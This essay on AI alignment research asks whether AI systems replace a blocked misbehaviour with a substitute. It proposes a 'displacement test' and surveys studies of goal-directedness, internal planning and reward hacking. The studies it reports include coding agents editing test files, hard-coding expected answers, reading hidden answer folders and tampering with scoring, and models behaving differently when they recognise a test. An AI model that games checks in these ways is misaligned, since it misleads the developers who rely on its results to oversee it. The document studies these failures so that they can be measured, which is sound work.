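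This is attractive but can still fail, because choosing the best of the remaining plans can favor those the filter wrongly allowed. In the toy model, even a very good filter failed once the system compared enough plans. Carlsmith recognizes this problem and names the nearest unblocked strategy as perhaps the most central concern about his approach. If an AI won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. He notes that, on the traditional argument, even an AI with perfect human virtues would find a suitably virtuous route to power.

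Carlsmith thinks the danger depends heavily on how many routes are open. Suppose the agent has ten ways to fake a pass, and its aversion has a 90% chance of covering each one, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one is about 65%. If the developers close all but two of the routes, by protecting the settings and by other means, that chance falls to 19%. He is therefore more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability, whose options people can still restrict, than about a superintelligence that could take over in countless ways.

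He also worries about how strong an aversion should be. Let V be the value the agent places on passing, q the chance that honest work succeeds, and w the strength of its aversion to faking a pass. If faking always works, the agent fakes a pass when V(1 − q) is greater than w. With the numbers in the table, V(1 − q) is 6 and w is 20, so the agent stays honest. If someone tells it that the company's survival depends on the tests and V rises to 50, V(1 − q) becomes 30 and the agent fakes a pass.

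If the agent gets good enough to fix the bug 90% of the time, V(1 − q) falls to 5, and the same aversion is enough even at the higher stakes. But people tend to give better agents harder tasks, which lowers q again. An infinitely strong aversion isn't a good solution either. Carlsmith expects that an AI with an absolute ban on lying might become obsessed with reducing the chance that anything it says counts as a lie. He would give the constraints a finite weight, large enough to outweigh the incentive to seek power but not so large that the AI becomes useless.

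Developers can't easily find out whether that balance is right because, as Soares also argues, they can't safely test an AI where it could do catastrophic damage. Carlsmith calls this problem "generalization without room for mistakes", but he doesn't think it is hopeless. For example, he is confident that his best friend wouldn't kill him given the chance, even though this has never been tested. But he finds it extremely scary to rely on untested trust in AIs whose motives nobody understands well.

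## How to measure whether a system searches for substitutes

Developers could more easily trust a patch if they could measure how readily a system replaces a blocked plan. Existing measurements only come close to this, by showing either how hard a model tries or whether it forms plans internally. A more direct test would block one route to an outcome and count how often the system takes another.

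### Ability, belief and willingness

An agent that gives up when a patch blocks its plan may not have looked for another plan, or it may have looked and found nothing. In the second case, a more capable version might succeed. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate willingness from ability by comparing a model's score on a task with the best score its abilities would allow:

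goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (best score its abilities allow − random score)

A model's goal-directedness is 0 if it acts at random and 1 if it makes full use of its abilities. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random gives 15 cm on average, the model's towers average 17 cm, and full use of its abilities would give 18 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because 17 cm is two thirds of the way from 15 to 18. A clumsier model that could manage at most 17 cm would score 1 for the same towers.

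The researchers tested each ability separately to estimate the best possible score. In the tower task, models could measure a block as often as they liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. The researchers first asked the models only to estimate one block's height, then simulated a builder who made errors as large as the models' and always picked the blocks that seemed tallest. In other tasks, models had to split as many as five blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while the environment replaced a fifth of their actions with random ones and inserted distracting passages from Wikipedia.

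Most of the eight models tested in spring 2025 did not make full use of their abilities. All took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each one only once and built a poor tower. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but not enough for it to use its abilities fully. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model.

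A further task is more like a patch, because the tower collapses and the model can either rebuild it or give up. Apart from the Gemini models, the more goal-directed models tended to be more persistent here too. But a model can rebuild the tower by repeating what it did before, without finding a substitute. The formula also covers only the goal in the prompt, so a model trained to keep answers short could score badly. And an agent can score highly while obeying every ban, by working very hard within the rules.

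An agent may also fail because it has a false picture of its situation. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, move through grids of open squares and walls to reach a goal square. They then trained a separate small network, called a probe, to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and usually placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions.

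The researchers then checked the model's moves against this reconstructed map. On average, 58% of its mistaken moves would have been right if the map had been accurate. Many of the failures therefore seem to come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of effort. But the map is imperfect evidence, because the model's moves overall fit the true grid slightly better than the reconstructed one.

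The researchers also tested whether the model acted out of habit. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. After they removed the door, the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. They suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. The model therefore pursued a goal competently but was also distracted by an association that didn't help it reach that goal.

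### Failures that vary from run to run

One might expect a system with the wrong goal to fail in the same way each time, and a system without a stable goal to fail differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested models with this in mind. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

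Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every failure is the same and 1 if the failures have no consistent direction.

Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice science and general knowledge questions, software bugs from SWE-bench, and questions about topics such as a model's own survival. In every setting, failures became less consistent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Because harder questions also take longer, the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent but about equally accurate.

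The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The team also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned to aim for the lowest point faster than they learned to reach it reliably.

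Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. They still worry that developers may train systems to pursue badly chosen goals. If they are right, many faults would not come from a persistent goal, so blocking one would not lead the system to search for a substitute.

The main published criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, argues that a model can steadily pursue a goal even if variance accounts for most of its error. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost entirely incoherent, although it hardly ever errs and could pursue goals contrary to its users' interests. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing. In a reply, the "Hot Mess" researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion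 and that some of their writing overstated the implications for alignment. They suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.

Simple arithmetic supports the critics. If a model passes a test with probability p, and a pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average squared error is 1 − p and the variance is p(1 − p), so the share of error due to variance is p. A model that sabotages its work in one run out of 100 and otherwise passes would have an error-incoherence of 99%. The figure would be the same whether the sabotage was a random slip or a plan the model carried out only when nobody seemed to be watching.

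A commenter under the critique added that the best strategy is sometimes random, as in games where a player has to be unpredictable. Another partly defended the study, arguing that a capable system that had settled on the wrong objective would usually know the best way to pursue it and would therefore fail consistently. On this view, inconsistent failures are some evidence that a system has not settled on the wrong objective. This seems fair, but the evidence is weak for systems that can tell when it is safe to misbehave.

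A test for substitutes has to record the agent's method as well as its result, because different methods can produce the same result. A coding agent might edit the test file in one run and write the expected answers into its code in the next. In the SWE-bench experiments, the researchers scored which tests each attempt passed, so an agent that cheated its way through every test would have no error.

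### Plans inside networks

Researchers have also looked for search inside networks, and the clearest example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game by reinforcement learning, with no built-in planning procedure, and found that 59 of its 96 channels held planned moves. Erasing the information stored in these channels cut the share of puzzles the network solved by about 58%, while erasing the other 37 cut it by about 11%. The number of channels does not fully explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the planning channels still cut the share by 41%.

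The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When a path runs into an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so an alternative can take over. If two paths are equally good, the one with slightly stronger activity suppresses the other. The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, an AI that has learned to pursue a goal by reasoning internally. They also cite earlier work in which this kind of network solved more puzzles when given extra time to process the opening position.

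This is very close to the process that patch resistance requires, and it developed through training in a network that nobody designed to search. The cheese-seeking mouse could not have shown it, because its mazes offered only one direct route. But the Sokoban network plays a single game, and its obstacles are walls, which make a path impossible rather than forbidden but still available.

A network may also plan without acting on its plans. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied the network behind the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, in which earlier work had found learned look-ahead. They read off the move the network favoured at each of its 15 layers. In 8,648 puzzles, a middle layer favoured the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, but the winning move usually involved a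 sacrifice, and the later layers favoured safer play. When the researchers shifted the network's activity away from this preference, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

A patch might work in the same way, as a learned caution that overrides whatever plan the rest of the network has found. That would support the view that patches can hold in systems that search. But the earlier layers still contained the winning move, and weakening the caution was enough to bring it back, so a patch of this kind could fail if anything weakened it, including later training.

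Evidence of planning inside language models is more modest. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen3 models sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To continue with "an accountant", a model has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters consistently got such sentences right. In these models, a representation of "accountant" was already active before they wrote the article, and switching it off made the right article less likely.

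The models planned much less when they wrote rhyming couplets. The larger ones found a rhyme more than half the time, and models often identified the rhyme in advance, but they seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it. Even successful planning of this kind involves only one future word, which is much simpler than comparing several ways around a ban.

Hanna and Ameisen also explain why reading a future word from a network's activity does not prove that the network plans. A network that counts 0, 2, 4, 6 has predictable future outputs but needs no plan. They require evidence that the representation causes both the future word and the words that lead up to it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) similarly distinguishes places where researchers can detect a plan from places where changing the plan changes the output. In the grid study, for example, a probe could predict the model's next move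 from its activity after reasoning 66% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But when Arghal and colleagues altered that activity in a single layer, the model's moves did not change. The moves changed only when the researchers intervened at every layer at once, and only at certain points in the text.

### The displacement test

None of these measurements shows what a system does when it loses a favoured option. The obvious way to find out is to take the option away. Suppose a coding agent has to pass a set of tests and has two shortcuts. Shortcut A is to edit the test file, and shortcut B is to type the expected answers into the program. The agent uses A in 20% of runs and B in 2%, and works honestly in the other 78%. The developers block A, leave B open and run the same tasks again. Displacement is then

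displacement = rise in B / fall in A

If A falls from 20% to 0% and B stays at 2%, displacement is zero. If B rises to 18%, displacement is 16/20, or 80%. The patch still helps a little in the second case, because total cheating falls from 22% to 18%, but a developer who counted only A would think it had worked perfectly.

With 1,000 runs before the block and 1,000 after, chance variation in B alone makes the 80% figure uncertain by about 13 percentage points in either direction. With 100 before and 100 after, the uncertainty is about 40 points.

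Some displacement would occur even without search. If the agent picks among fixed habits and the remaining ones keep their proportions, removing A raises B from 2% to 2.5%, which is a displacement of 2.5%. But displacement without search can be much higher if the agent cheats mainly on hard tasks. In the next table, all the cheating happens in the hardest quarter.

| | Hardest quarter | Other tasks | All tasks |
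|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut A before the block | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Shortcut B before the block | 8% | 0% | 2% |
| Honest work before the block | 12% | 100% | 78% |
| Shortcut B afterwards, with no search | 40% | 0% | 10% |

Here B rises by 8 points although the agent has not searched for anything, so displacement is 40%. A result of 80% would still be well above this, but 30% would not be evidence of search. Researchers should therefore work out the displacement expected without search for each task, or at least for each level of difficulty, before they interpret a result.

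They should also check for shortcuts nobody thought to count. If A falls by 20 points and B stays the same, but the share of runs that pass the tests with a faulty program falls by only 5 points, some third method accounts for the other 15.

### What similar experiments have found

The closest experiment to this test is Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which gave 13 models from four companies multi-step, office-like tasks. The models could cheat by skipping checks, reading answers from files they had no reason to open, or tampering with the scoring. The cheating rate ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. When Thaman closed off some of the shortcuts, the overall rate fell from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the models completed as many tasks as before.

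Thaman counted six kinds of cheating, so a large shift from one kind to another should have kept the total high. In one task, the model o3 had copied its answers from a hidden folder instead of searching a log file. Once the folder was gone, it searched the log honestly. This supports the objection, since the models were not retrained and most of the cheating did not reappear elsewhere. But every task had an honest solution, and the automatic rules for detecting cheating might miss a method that no earlier model had used.

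Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found the opposite during training. They rewarded a 14-billion-parameter coding model for passing tests that had three known weaknesses. One shortcut was to return an object that counts as equal to anything, so that every comparison with the right answer succeeds. When they blocked some of the shortcuts, the model switched to whichever one still earned reward. The two experiments differ in many other ways, but the contrast is what one would expect if the continued training had done most of the searching, as in SocioHack.

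*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) could be used for a proper displacement test. It plants several checkable shortcuts in the same games, such as a file containing the solution or a bug in the rules. Reading the solution file reliably helped models win, but they often failed to win by using the bugs. If researchers blocked the file and left only a bug that a model could not use, low displacement would be weak evidence of how the model responds to patches.

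### Controls

Blocking a behaviour can change what an agent does just by disrupting its routine. To measure this effect, researchers can also block an equally common behaviour that does not help the agent to pass. Suppose the agent prints a progress message in 20% of runs, mostly on the same tasks where it cheats. If blocking the message raises B from 2% to 5%, about 3 of the 16 points in the main test may come from disruption. That leaves 13 points, a displacement of 65%.

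Developers can also vary what the agent stands to gain. According to Everitt and colleagues, psychologists distinguish habits from goal-directed behaviour partly by whether the behaviour depends on the value of the outcome. If developers tell the agent that the test results no longer matter, an agent that plans has no reason to use either shortcut, but one acting from habit may continue. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) recommends similar comparisons. In its example, a dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a routine and is not trying to change the owner's beliefs.

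One of the AI examples that Smith and colleagues discuss involves a substitute for a blocked behaviour. Researchers trained a model to summarize loan applications, rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalized it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language. Smith and colleagues say the model might have planned to hide the information or acquired a reflex for describing some nationalities more harshly. They consider a reflex more likely in such a narrow task, but think only further experiments could settle which explanation is right.

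Researchers should also repeat the test with several search budgets, for instance by letting the agent reason longer or compare more drafts. If search produces the substitutes, displacement should rise with the budget until the agent finds B whenever B is available. It should stay roughly level if fixed habits produce them. The researchers need to assign the budgets themselves, because runs that happen to be long often involve harder tasks. Hägele and colleagues found that natural differences in length affected consistency far more than the budgets they set did. A larger budget may also help the agent find an honest solution, so displacement could fall for a reason unrelated to the patch.

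The logs can show whether an agent looked for a substitute before or after it was blocked. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) uses "search" only for building several competing options at a decision point, and treats trying something new after a failure as replanning, though both can produce a substitute. If an agent always tries shortcut A first and turns to shortcut B only after the block stops it, developers could prevent much of the displacement by ending the run at the first forbidden attempt. Ending the run there would not help with an agent that considers both shortcuts in advance and starts with B.

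Finally, the model's weights must stay the same between the two measurements. If rewarded training continues, as in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues, nobody can tell whether the network found the substitute or training selected it. When the patch is itself a round of training, the weights will change, but developers can still compare the model before and after, as long as they do not reward it for passing the tests in the meantime.

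### Results that could mislead

Low displacement may only mean that the agent could not find B. *PlanBench-XL* (2026) blocks some of the tools agents would normally use and finds that their performance drops. It argues that more interaction alone would not fix this, because the agents have to work out intermediate goals and describe in words the tools they need. A simple check is to ask the agent outright for another way to pass. If it finds B in only a tenth of the tasks even when asked, low displacement is weak evidence that it is unwilling to use B.

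Models that recognize a test are a harder problem. They may avoid B because they are being tested, which would make displacement look too low. They may also use B because an environment with one blocked shortcut and another in plain view looks like a puzzle they are supposed to solve, which would make displacement look too high. Smith and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in tests of deception, where a model in a fictional scenario may just be role-playing. Researchers can reduce both problems by using tasks from ordinary work and comparing the results with logs from real use, but a sufficiently perceptive model might still recognize the test.

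A patch can also discourage behaviors it does not name. If the developers forbid the agent to edit the test file, it may conclude that they object to all fake passes and stop using B as well. Displacement would then be zero or negative even if the system can search for substitutes, so this result is not evidence that it does not search. Researchers can distinguish this effect from a failure to search by running the test twice, once with an explicit ban on A and once with A silently made impossible, for example by moving the test file out of reach.

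| Silent removal of A | Explicit ban on A | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High displacement | High displacement | The system searches and takes the ban narrowly |
| High displacement | Low displacement | The system searches, but the ban taught a broader lesson |
| Low displacement | Low displacement | The system searches little, cannot find B or has recognized the test |
| Low displacement | High displacement | The ban drew attention to cheating |

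Silent removal is an imperfect comparison because it gives the agent no reason to think anyone objects to shortcuts. An agent that switches to B after silent removal has not disobeyed anyone, so the test needs both versions.

### What would count for each side

If the objection is right, displacement will stay near the no-search figure for each task, even after silent removal and with large budgets, in models that can find B when asked. If this result held across many kinds of task, it would be strong evidence that the models search little for substitutes. People who expect patches to fail predict that displacement will be well above the no-search figure, increase with the search budget, and disappear when passing no longer matters.

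High displacement after silent removal and low displacement after a ban would be hard for both to explain. The system would be doing the kind of search that, according to the objection, trained networks mostly lack, yet the patch would hold. Optimists such as Pope would have the best explanation, since they expect corrections to generalize whether or not a system searches. Researchers would still have to check that A does not return in unfamiliar contexts, because a correction that holds only in some contexts can fail without any displacement.

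If a displacement test found no substitution, the result would apply only to the model and tasks tested. Some models that almost never cheated on Thaman's standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses reward hacking only while the model can still solve the task honestly. A displacement test on easy tasks could therefore miss substitution even in today's models.

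Greater capability could change the result even if the model's goals stay the same. As in the toy model of search, a larger search can find rare options that a smaller one misses, so a system that seems to have no substitute for a patched behavior may just not have searched far enough to find one. More capable models might also infer the purpose of a ban more accurately, which would reduce displacement, or recognize tests more often, which would make the measurement less reliable.

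Developers can run the test on models of increasing size and look for a trend, though a trend can break. Measurements from inside the models may give earlier warning. Hanna and Ameisen found the beginnings of planning in Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, which still often chose the wrong article ("a" or "an"). Beigi and colleagues regularly asked their coding model whether a given solution was correct, whether the tests would accept it and why. Its answers showed a growing understanding of the tests' weaknesses before it began to cheat often, and they helped predict how much it would cheat later. When the researchers switched to a reward that only correct programs could earn, the cheating stopped but the understanding remained. The cheating quickly returned after they brought back the faulty tests.
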